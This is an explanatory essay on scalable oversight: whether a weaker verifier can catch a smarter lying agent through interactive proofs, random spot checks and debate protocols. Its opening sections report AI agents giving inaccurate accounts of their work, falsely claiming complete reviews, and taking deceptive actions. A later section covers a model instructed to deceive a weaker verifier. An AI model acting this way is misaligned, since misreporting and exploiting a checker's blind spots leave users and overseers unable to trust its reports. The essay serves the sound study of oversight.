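# Can a weaker interrogator get reliable information from a smarter agent that lies?

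## The question, and what "reliable" means

People often have to act on the word of someone who knows more than they do and may have reasons to mislead them. Patients rely on surgeons this way, and courts rely on expert witnesses. Can the questioner get reliable answers, and is that still possible as the other party becomes more capable? Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this problem since the 1980s, and psychologists have studied a practical version in police interviews. AI safety researchers took it up later because they expected AI systems to do work that the people who requested it could not check.

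Suppose a manager hires a database specialist to repair a company's ordering system but cannot read the code. The specialist reports that the repair is finished and the tests went well. The manager can ask how the tests went, repeat the question a few days later, demand to see a result, or call in a second specialist. An honest specialist and a lying one may describe the tests in exactly the same words, and the manager has to decide whether to switch the system back on. In this example, the manager is the interrogator, the less capable party who asks the questions and must decide what to believe, and the specialist is the respondent, the more capable party who answers and may lie.

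Something very close to this happens with AI systems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a user complained that a program could not find its database tables. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, added some code and reported that the tables would now exist before anything looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user objected, and found that the code discarded every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment. In the paper's random sample of 435 such work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

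That user had an easy test, a restart, whose result did not depend on anything the agent said. The question is hard when the interrogator has no such test, or has one for only a small part of the work.

### Four kinds of gap

The respondent's advantage is the capability gap, which has at least four parts: knowledge, reasoning, persuasion, and the ability to predict the interrogator. Only the specialist has seen the server logs. Even if the manager saw them too, the specialist could follow a chain of consequences that the manager could not. The specialist may also be better at making a weak case sound strong, and may be able to foresee what the manager will ask and which answers the manager will bother to check.

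A method can work well against one of these and fail against another. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give an example in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organizer notices that Lee is both a keynote speaker and a panelist, and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The panel starts at 10:15, fifteen minutes before the keynote ends, so the claim is false. The reasoning gap hardly matters here, because comparing two times is easy even though building a schedule is hard. Persuasion matters little as well, because no explanation can change the fact that the sessions overlap.

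The organizer needs records that the model did not write, because checking the model's work against its own records proves nothing. The organizer also has to avoid predictable checks. If the organizer always checks the keynote speakers, a model that has learned this can leave its conflicts in the minor sessions. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having the organizer choose the item to check at random, so the model can't predict it.

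Whether a method works against a smarter respondent depends on what the respondent is better at. If the organizer asks the model to explain its schedule and judges how convincing the explanation sounds, this may work tolerably when the model merely knows more. It fails when the model is the better persuader, and nothing alerts the organizer to the failure. A second specialist would close much of the manager's knowledge gap, but the manager would still have to choose between two experts and might choose the one who talks better. Surprise questions stop giving an interviewer an advantage once the respondent can guess them.

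### Lies, errors and selective truth

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept. That belief is hard to establish for language models, because most of their false statements come with no evidence that the model knows the truth. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) finds an exception in models from Chinese developers, who train them to suppress some political topics. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, the Qwen3 models it studied usually gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which indicates that they have the knowledge.

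The agent with the database fix, for example, probably made an honest mistake. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports another case from its own offices. Claude presented a piece of work as "verified by tonight's run" although the code had changed since the run, and the user had to push it to test the final version. Claude had access to the facts that refuted its claim, so an honest mistake is a less convincing explanation here, though still a possible one.

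METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have finished them.

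Lies and honest mistakes both leave an interrogator misinformed, but the difference affects which methods work. When asked a follow-up question, an honest respondent who has made a mistake will look again and may find it, as the database agent did, while a liar can use the question to make the story more convincing. Methods that look for signs of deception in the speaker miss sincere errors. Methods that test the claim itself can catch both lies and errors, provided they check the right thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, separates numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers attached to the wrong experiment. Searching the logs for a number would expose an invented one but miss a misattributed one.

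Selective truth is harder still, because it need not contain any false sentences. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review, then checked the recorded actions to see which files each model had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. It admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, falsely claimed a complete review in 409, and did not mention the gap in the remaining 213.

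A test that counts only false statements, and not silent omissions, would rank Grok-4.6 as more honest than Claude Opus 5, even though Grok's reports misled the reader more often. Grok made an explicit false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 54, so its reports were misleading in 76% of those reviews. Opus made an explicit false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews, or 59%, and never left the gap unmentioned.

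In runs where the model falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% in runs where it opened every file. In a follow-up experiment within the Claude and GPT families, the stronger models were about as likely as the weaker ones to present a partial review as complete.

A model can improve on one kind of dishonesty without improving on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors. It also reports that the model is more willing than other recent Claude models to say things it knows are false, when its standing instructions ask for this and it judges the harm to be low.

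### Two ways to be wrong

An interrogator can believe a false claim, which is a false acceptance, or disbelieve a true claim from an honest respondent, which is a false rejection. Proof theorists call a procedure sound if it keeps the probability of false acceptance low against every liar, and complete if it keeps the probability of false rejection low. An interrogator can trivially achieve soundness alone by disbelieving every claim, or completeness alone by believing every claim, but learns nothing from asking in either case.

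The two goals are in tension. Zhang and colleagues point out that each additional check helps catch false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the respondent may answer badly or the interrogator may make a mistake. If a true claim passes each check with probability 98%, and one failure is enough to reject it, it passes fifty independent checks only 36% of the time.

A single figure for accuracy hides all this, and it can be badly misleading when lies are rare. Suppose that 5% of a respondent's answers are lies, and that a test gives the right verdict on 80% of the lies and on 80% of the truths. Out of 1,000 answers:

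| | Test flags it | Test passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truths | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 answers that the test flags, only 40 are lies, or about 17%, so a flag alone does not justify an accusation. An interrogator who believed every answer would be right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the test, but would catch no lies. The test is still useful because 98.7% of the answers it passes are true, up from 95% of all answers, and the interrogator can use the flags to decide where to look next.

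The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are lies. Yang and colleagues found a bad claim in 37% of work reports. If the base rate were also 37%, about 70% of the flags would be correct, but at a base rate of 1%, only 4% would be. The interrogator seldom knows the base rate, and a clever respondent can control it, for example by lying only in the one answer out of a hundred that matters.

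### A guarantee and an average

Suppose that someone has measured both error rates carefully. What do they say about the next liar?

Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. On 419 reports it reached a macro-F1 of 93%, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. That average is good, but the agents wrote their reports with no knowledge of the detector, so it does not show how the detector would perform against an agent that had learned what it overlooks. Zhang and colleagues note that language models used as judges agree well with human preferences overall, yet favour answers because of their length or position, or because the judge wrote them. A respondent that knows of such a bias can exploit it on every question, and a high average score does not rule this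 out.

The random check of the conference schedule offers a different kind of assurance. Suppose the claim "no conflicts" consists of J separate requirements. If the schedule contains any conflict, checking one requirement chosen uniformly at random exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model answers and however clever it is. This guarantee assumes only that the list of requirements is complete, the records are genuine, and the organizer compares the times correctly. Zhang and colleagues relax the last assumption. If the organizer checks correctly only nine times in ten, the guaranteed chance of catching a conflict drops to 0.9/J.

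An interrogator's average success rate describes only the respondents it was measured on, and a more capable respondent may be better at lying without being caught by the same test. A guarantee that covers every liar still applies as the gap in ability widens, provided its assumptions hold.

However, a guarantee can require so much checking that it saves no work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of failures by AI agents, 10.3% of the reports describe agents misstating what they had done. One user in the study found that one of 15 files had never been properly updated, although the agent had reported otherwise. Had this user opened one file at random, the chance of finding the fault would have been 1 in 15. To push the chance of missing it below 5%, the user would have had to open all 15 files.

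### Ways of asking, and four views of them

AI researchers call the manager's questioning of a single specialist consultancy. One strong agent argues for an answer, which may be wrong, and a weaker judge decides, sometimes after asking questions. In a debate, two strong agents argue opposite sides before the weaker judge, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. A consistency check tests whether answers agree with one another, and the judge can run it without knowing which answers are true. For example, the manager might ask on Friday how long the tests took in total, and on Monday when each one began and ended.

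There are roughly four camps on how much any of this can achieve. Theorists of interactive proofs, a field that goes back to work by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s, hold that random checks can constrain a liar of any strength if the claim has a suitable structure. Researchers on debate, following a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, prefer to have a second strong agent expose the first. Psychologists who study police interviewing, such as Aldert Vrij, hold that well-chosen questions make liars reveal that they are lying. Sceptics, the best known in AI safety probably being Eliezer Yudkowsky, reply that a liar sufficiently smarter than the interrogator may leave nothing for the interrogator to find.

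## The first view: random checks can bind a stronger liar

The strongest results in the interrogator's favour come from theorists of interactive proofs, who have proved that a weak interrogator can get reliable answers to some kinds of question from a liar of unlimited intelligence.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, which proposed a new kind of mathematical proof. The reader of a traditional proof checks a text line by line, while the reader of an interactive proof has to ask questions and accepts a very small risk of believing a false statement. The respondent, called the prover, may have unlimited computing power, may know the interrogator's whole procedure in advance, and may lie in any way that helps. The interrogator, called the verifier, has limited time but can flip coins whose results the prover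 cannot predict.

### An interrogation in which intelligence does not help

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. For example, one graph might join six points in a single ring, and another might join six points in two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but no renaming turns the ring into the triangles. This is easy to see in graphs this small, but with thousands of points, a verifier may be unable to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic.

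Suppose the prover claims that the two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, renames its points at random, shows the prover the result, and asks which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If the graphs are isomorphic, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so a lying prover can only guess. The liar passes one round with probability 1/2, and twenty rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

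A smarter liar does no better, because nothing the liar can see reveals the answer to the verifier's question. The liar can't predict the answer either, because the verifier chooses by flipping a fair coin. The verifier doesn't have to understand the graphs or judge whether the prover sounds honest. But the coin flips have to stay secret, because a prover who can read the verifier's random numbers, for instance from the memory of a shared computer, will pass every round.

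A prover can show that two graphs are the same by writing down how to rename the vertices of one to get the other. Showing that they differ is harder. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives an interactive proof that they differ, and its abstract states that no efficient proof of any kind was known before. The verifier's coin flips make this possible. According to *lecture 17* of an MIT cryptography course, a verifier without randomness could check only claims that already have a short written proof. If the prover could foresee every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and that would serve as the proof.

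### Checking a sum that is too long to add up

The graph test handles one special problem. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced a much more general technique, the sumcheck protocol. It lets a verifier check the total of an enormous number of terms without adding them up.

A small example shows all the steps. Let g(x,y) = 2x + xy + 3y, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, so that counting past 100 starts again at 0. When x and y are either 0 or 1, g takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. A liar claims that the total is 12. Suppose the verifier has no time to add four numbers but can compute g at a single point.

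The verifier asks the prover to leave x open and add up g over y only. An honest prover would send g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 5x + 3. The verifier would put in x = 0 and x = 1 and get 3 and 8, which add up to 11. The liar has claimed 12, so it must send a different formula. That formula has to be a straight line, because x appears in g only to the first power and the verifier rejects anything more complicated. The liar sends 6x + 3, which gives 3 and 9. These add up to 12, so the lie passes this test.

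Now the verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x. The lines 5x + 3 and 6x + 3 meet only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the liar's formula gives the correct value, and the liar can avoid detection by telling the truth from then on. The chance of this is 1/101. With any other number, the liar has to defend a new false claim. If the verifier picks 10, for example, the liar's formula gives 63, but the true value is 53.

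In the second round, x stays at 10 and the verifier asks for the formula in y. The honest answer is g(10,y) = 20 + 13y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 53. The liar needs a line whose values there add up to 63, and sends 20 + 23y. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. Both x and y now have values, so the verifier can calculate g(10,7) = 20 + 70 + 21 = 111 without the prover, which is 10 modulo 101. The liar's formula gives 181, which is 80 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects the claim.

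In this round too, the liar could have escaped only if the verifier had picked the one number at which the two lines meet. The liar therefore has two chances of at most 1/101 each, so it succeeds with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%. A cleverer choice of formulas would not raise this limit, because two different straight lines never meet more than once. The limit does depend on the liar having to commit to a formula before it learns which number the verifier will try.

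The method is useful when the sum is long. With 100 variables instead of two, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far more than any computer could add, but the verifier asks only 100 questions and computes g once. If each variable appears only to the first power and the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, a liar's chance of success is at most about 100/2⁶¹, less than one in ten quadrillion.

### How much a verifier can learn this way

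Adi Shamir used the sumcheck idea to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a fast verifier by interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game under perfect play, on boards of any size, provided that the game ends within a reasonable number of moves. A written proof that White can force a win might need a reply to every possible line of play, which would fill more pages than anyone could read. Because the two classes are equal, a prover can still convince the verifier in a conversation of manageable length, but no single prover can convince such a verifier of anything outside PSPACE.

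A verifier can check more claims with a second prover, if the two provers cannot communicate during questioning. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that this arrangement, called MIP, covers the class NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs are exponentially long. The provers may agree on their lies beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier is asking the other. To avoid contradictions, they must answer as if reading from one fixed text, which the verifier can test at random places. Police question suspects separately for the same reason, and questioning separate copies of a language model is a looser version of the idea.

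These theorems let even the honest prover have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum later made the approach more practical with "doubly efficient" proofs, in which an honest prover needs only a reasonable amount of time and the verifier needs far less. A dishonest prover may still have unlimited computing power. The verifier saves the most time when a computation has many steps that can run in parallel and no very long chain of dependent steps.

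### Why some random checks are so much stronger than others

Randomness alone doesn't produce results like these. Suppose the conference schedule has 20 items to check and exactly one is in conflict. If the organizer draws items at random, with repeats allowed, it takes 59 draws to bring the probability of missing the conflict below 5%. Checking every item once would take 20 checks and miss nothing.

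In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a test for a prover's claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Multiplying A and B again would take the verifier as long as it took the prover. Instead, the verifier picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by t. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of Freivalds' test takes three million because it only multiplies tables by single columns.

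If C is wrong anywhere, the test exposes it with probability at least 1/2. Suppose the entry in row j and column k is wrong, and fix every number in t except the k-th. Changing the k-th number from 0 to 1 changes the error in row j of the result by exactly the error in that entry. The row's error therefore cannot be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two values exposes the mistake, and the verifier picks between them with a coin flip. This holds even if C has other mistakes, because their contribution to the row's error stays fixed while the k-th number changes.

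Each round thus at least halves the liar's chance of escaping, so after five rounds it is at most 1/32, or about 3%. The bound is the same whether C has one wrong entry or a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, five rounds take 15 million multiplications, compared with the billion the verifier would otherwise need.

In the schedule, an error in one item shows up only when the organizer looks at that item. In the matrix test, an equally small error shows up in about half of all possible questions. In sumcheck, a false formula is wrong at 100 of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. The matrix test and sumcheck both use algebra to turn an error in one place into errors at many of the places the verifier might look. The first view is strongest for claims with this structure, and a liar will prefer claims that lack it.

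### When the answer depends on human judgment

All these proofs need a task stated in formal terms. The proof of IP = PSPACE starts by translating logic into arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The verifier can then evaluate the formula at numbers such as 10 and 7, even though they aren't truth values.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a language model that has drafted a long legal contract. Someone wants to know whether every passage is correct, meaning that a competent lawyer would approve it. Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, which the parties to a proof can consult but not look inside. The lawyer can give a verdict on clause 12, but no one can rewrite the lawyer's judgment as a polynomial and evaluate it at a point between two clauses, so the usual algebraic method fails. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute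 holds that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it still works when both parties can consult an oracle.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no method can work in general without the algebra. The "ROM" of their title is the random oracle model, in which each of the oracle's answers is random and independent of the others. They showed that some computations have no interactive proof in which the verifier consults the oracle substantially less often than the computation does.

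Suppose, for example, that the contract has 1,000 clauses, and that the lawyer would approve 999 and reject one. The liar follows the honest prover's procedure but replaces the one rejection with an approval. Every message it sends is then exactly what an honest prover would send about a sound contract, so no follow-up question to the liar can expose the lie. If the verifier asks the lawyer about 50 clauses, it has a 5% chance of including the bad one. In the other 95% of cases, everything the verifier sees is consistent with a sound contract, so if it accepts sound contracts, it will accept this one too.

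Longer conversations don't help. Neither does assuming that the liar has limited computing power, because this lie takes no more computing than honesty does. Barbara and colleagues also proved a related result about claims that a hidden solution exists, such as a password that passes a long series of tests. In general, a verifier can't check such a claim using messages from the prover that are much shorter than the solution, even if the verifier may ask the oracle many questions.

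### Three ways around the impossibility

One response is to add a second prover who argues the other side and points the verifier to the bad clause. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally capable provers, at least one of them truthful, so they keep the single prover and restrict the task.

The protocol starts with robust computations, whose result stays the same even if some small fraction ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. The prover writes down every question in the computation with the oracle's answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that the prover can't change any entry later. It then proves that the computation, run with these answers, gives the result it claimed. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, makes the prover reveal them, and asks the real oracle the same questions.

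If ε is 1%, the verifier asks the oracle 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. If more than 1% of the entries are false, the chance that all 200 checked entries are correct is at most about 13%, and repeating the procedure lowers that chance. If fewer than 1% are false, they don't change the result.

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to expect robustness where human judgment is involved, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is not worth much. They suggest creating robustness through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

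The argument is convincing for a question like whether a long report is mostly accurate, unless the case is borderline. It is much less convincing for the contract, where the client fears a single ruinous clause. Taking a majority vote on each clause doesn't solve this problem. With one opinion on each of 1,000 clauses, the liar has to falsify one answer in 1,000. With five opinions on each clause, it has to falsify three answers in 5,000, which is a smaller share. The extra opinions protect against random human error but make it harder for spot checks to catch a targeted lie.

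Chen and colleagues also offer a protocol for low-degree oracles, whose answers all lie on a fairly simple polynomial. The algebraic check works again here because a false set of answers differs from the true one almost everywhere. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone trustworthy has to supply its value at the random point, and that value depends on every record in the database. It is unknown whether human judgment has anything close to this structure.

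The protocols differ considerably in the resources they require. In the table, d is the number of successive stages at which the computation's questions depend on the oracle's earlier answers, and D is the length of the computation's longest chain of steps. The figures omit slow-growing factors.

| Assumption | Which liars it covers | Questions the verifier puts to the oracle | Rounds of conversation |
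|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | All | About d/ε | About d × D |
| Robust computation | Those who cannot break the cryptography | About 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle | Those who cannot break the cryptography | 1 | A few |

The column on liars matters most for an interrogator who faces a much smarter liar. The protocols that require less work from the verifier assume that the liar can't solve certain mathematical problems, so they lose the original guarantee of security against a prover of any strength. The protocol that keeps this guarantee requires much more work from the verifier, and that work grows with the total number of oracle questions in the computation.

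Chen and colleagues have not tried any of these protocols on a real task. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, even when the computation is far too long to run. A manager who can't describe, step by step, how to establish that the company's database works can't use these protocols. Irving, in a post for the AI Security Institute, points out that this kind of model also assumes that running the full computation would give a safe answer. If the human judges all share a blind spot, the spot checks will confirm their mistake.

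*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that a prover cannot, in general, keep its data confidential while proving claims that depend on an oracle. This result and the earlier impossibility no longer apply if the oracle digitally signs each answer. The liar in the contract example would then have to produce a signed approval of the bad clause, and it can't forge the lawyer's signature. The verifier can check a proof that all the signatures are valid without asking the lawyer anything.

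This method needs neither robustness nor an honest opponent, but the verifier has to trust the signer. A laboratory that signs its own test results may well deserve this trust. When the signer is a person, the method saves little human effort, because the lawyer still has to read and sign a verdict on every clause.

### Verifiers who make mistakes

The theorems so far assume that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, but people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues work out what remains of the guarantees when both sides can err.

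In their protocol, the verifier keeps a score that starts at 1. Each check has an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes it, and this limit allows for the verifier's own mistakes. When the claim passes, the verifier divides the score by that limit. To keep false acceptance below 5%, the verifier accepts once the score reaches 20. A single failed check ends the review. Zhang and colleagues prove that the 5% guarantee holds against every strategy the prover could use, including ones that adapt to earlier questions.

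They apply this to Freivalds' test on tables of 20 rows and 20 columns. They assume that a person carries out each round correctly a little over 99% of the time, so each round that a claim passes almost doubles its score. The score is about 15 after four rounds, which is too low, and about 31 after five. But each round also gives a true claim roughly a 2% chance of failing, which leaves it at least a 91% chance of acceptance after five rounds. A sixth round would lower that minimum below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues require, so only a five-round test meets both targets.

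Checking the product by multiplying the tables directly misses the target in this example. The method is exact in principle, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person completes the long calculation correctly only 93.8% of the time, which allows up to 6.2% false acceptance. They measured no human reviewers, so the comparison rests entirely on assumed numbers. When they halve the assumed mental load of the direct method, it also meets both targets.

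If a schedule has 100 requirements and the organizer checks correctly nine times in ten, the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. The protocol also lets the organizer follow up suspicious answers, but it gives no credit for follow-ups because nothing guarantees that they would expose a lie. If only one question in five is random, the organizer needs 1,663 passes. Over so many rounds, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives is practically zero, so asking more questions cannot make up for checks this weak.

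The guarantee also needs a limit on the organizer's error rate that holds whatever the prover does. A clever liar could supply accurate records arranged so that the comparison is easy to get wrong. An average error rate measured on people reading clearly presented records would not cover this case. The graph test makes the liar's skill at presentation irrelevant, but that skill matters when the verifier is a person who can be confused.

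### Language models in both roles

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used the form of an interactive proof to decide which of a language model's answers to believe. In their method, Prover–Verifier Deliberation, one model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, which is often weaker, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks most suspicious. The system treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

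Sedoc and colleagues say that the mathematical guarantees do not carry over. The verifier model picks its challenges by judgment, so they have no known probability of exposing a false answer. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

It did fairly well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues report that with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. *Trust but Verify* gives a lower figure for the same pair, 84.2%, with a larger share of questions accepted. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. With two Gemini models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

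The method was better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones. Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong initial answers unchanged, but did not accept 50 of the 151 correct ones. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 2 of 45 wrong answers, but did not accept 46% of the correct ones.

Most of those wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test in which they gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18 (9%), an increase that could easily be chance. These rates are encouraging, but they come from two sets of instructions to one model. A prover trained against Haiku might fool it much more often.

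The results were worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert-level problems. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its correct ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Approval was still a useful signal in a stronger pair, where Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers but also 37% of its wrong ones.

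Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Freivalds' test doesn't require such knowledge, because a random column of zeros and ones can expose a wrong entry even when the verifier has no idea where to look.

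## The second view: let two strong agents expose each other

If a liar hides one bad clause in a 1,000-clause contract, a second agent that is equally capable and has a reason to object could point it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds a method on this idea. Two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

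Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. The first agent, Alice, proposes Alaska. The second, Bob, proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge hears nothing about beaches, prices or other destinations, but Alice's only safe opening is still the best destination, since Bob can beat any other by naming a better one.

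A debate can be short because it follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, with each agent steering towards a point the other can't answer. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. Theorists have since worked out a good deal about when it must be true and how it can fail.

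### Ten halvings

Suppose a list of 1,024 invoices totals $500,000. Alice claims the total is $500,700, and Bob disputes it. The judge has time to do a few additions and look at one invoice.

Alice now has to give separate totals for invoices 1 to 512 and 513 to 1,024. If the two totals don't add up to $500,700, the judge rejects her claim at once. If they do, at least one is false. Bob names a half with a false total, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way.

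| Halvings so far | Invoices in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | $500,700 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | $260,700 | $260,000 |
| 2 | 769–1,024 | $129,700 | $129,000 |
| 3 | 769–896 | $63,700 | $63,000 |
| 10 | 803 | $1,150 | $450 |

After ten halvings only invoice 803 remains, and the judge reads it. A list of a million invoices would take twenty. Alice gains nothing by spreading the error over both halves, because Bob can then challenge either half. If her total is true and Bob is the liar, she gives true totals at every step and the last invoice proves her right.

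The judge never adds up the list, but Bob has to, because at every stage he must know which half has the false total. If he picked halves at random, he would reach a single false invoice in only one debate out of 1,024.

### What two perfect players can show a judge

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle how many prime numbers lie below a huge limit, and the judge has to test only one number. The method also works for a deterministic simulation that runs for an exponential number of steps. Alice states the result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left for the judge to check.

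Their general theorem is that debate reaches PSPACE, the same class that a single prover reaches under IP = PSPACE, but the proof is much simpler. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game of manageable length. Alice claims that she has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second move, and so on, until a quick check of the final position shows that she has won. Whichever player is right about this claim has a winning answer to every move the other can make. If both play perfectly, one finished game therefore gives the judge the right verdict about the whole tree of possible games.

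Unlike the algebraic proof of IP = PSPACE, this argument still works when the computation can query an oracle. The judge only has to check the final position, and if that depends on a lawyer's view of clause 12, the judge can ask the lawyer. Chen and colleagues want to do without the second agent, but they accept that adding one restores the result.

The judge still has to get the last small question right. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The agents narrow the dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows basic logic might be able to check that the conclusion follows without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this. They also worry that judges will accept false claims they already believed.

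### Doubly-efficient debate

Perfect play can require unlimited computing power, and the theorem assumes both agents have it. Real agents have limits, and a liar might win by forcing the honest agent to do more computation than it can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore sets a stricter condition. The honest agent must be able to win with little more work than the task itself takes, even if the liar has unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work than either agent.

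Their simplest protocol meets this condition with cross-examination, which in this theory means questioning separate copies of an agent that cannot communicate with each other. Alice writes out every step of her work, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself. A copy of Alice answering a question about step 12 doesn't know which other steps Bob has attacked, so she can't adapt her story to his objections. Deleting the earlier messages from a language model's input has the same effect as making a new copy.

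Human judgment adds a complication, because people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Perhaps three raters in four would say that a particular study has such a flaw. Irving and colleagues had found no good protocol for tasks with chance in them, since a liar could choose the chance outcomes so that every step looked plausible and the final result was a freak. The 2023 protocol deals with this step by step:

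1. Alice states the probability that a rater would say yes at this step, for example 75%.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a number between 0 and 1, neither having seen the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the step counts as a yes. One honest random number is enough to make the result random, so neither agent can steer it.
3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. If he doesn't, they go on to the next step.
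4. If Bob stops, the verifier puts this one question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never stops, the verifier accepts the final result.

The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task, but it does depend on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in human opinion. If the probability that a human answers yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points.

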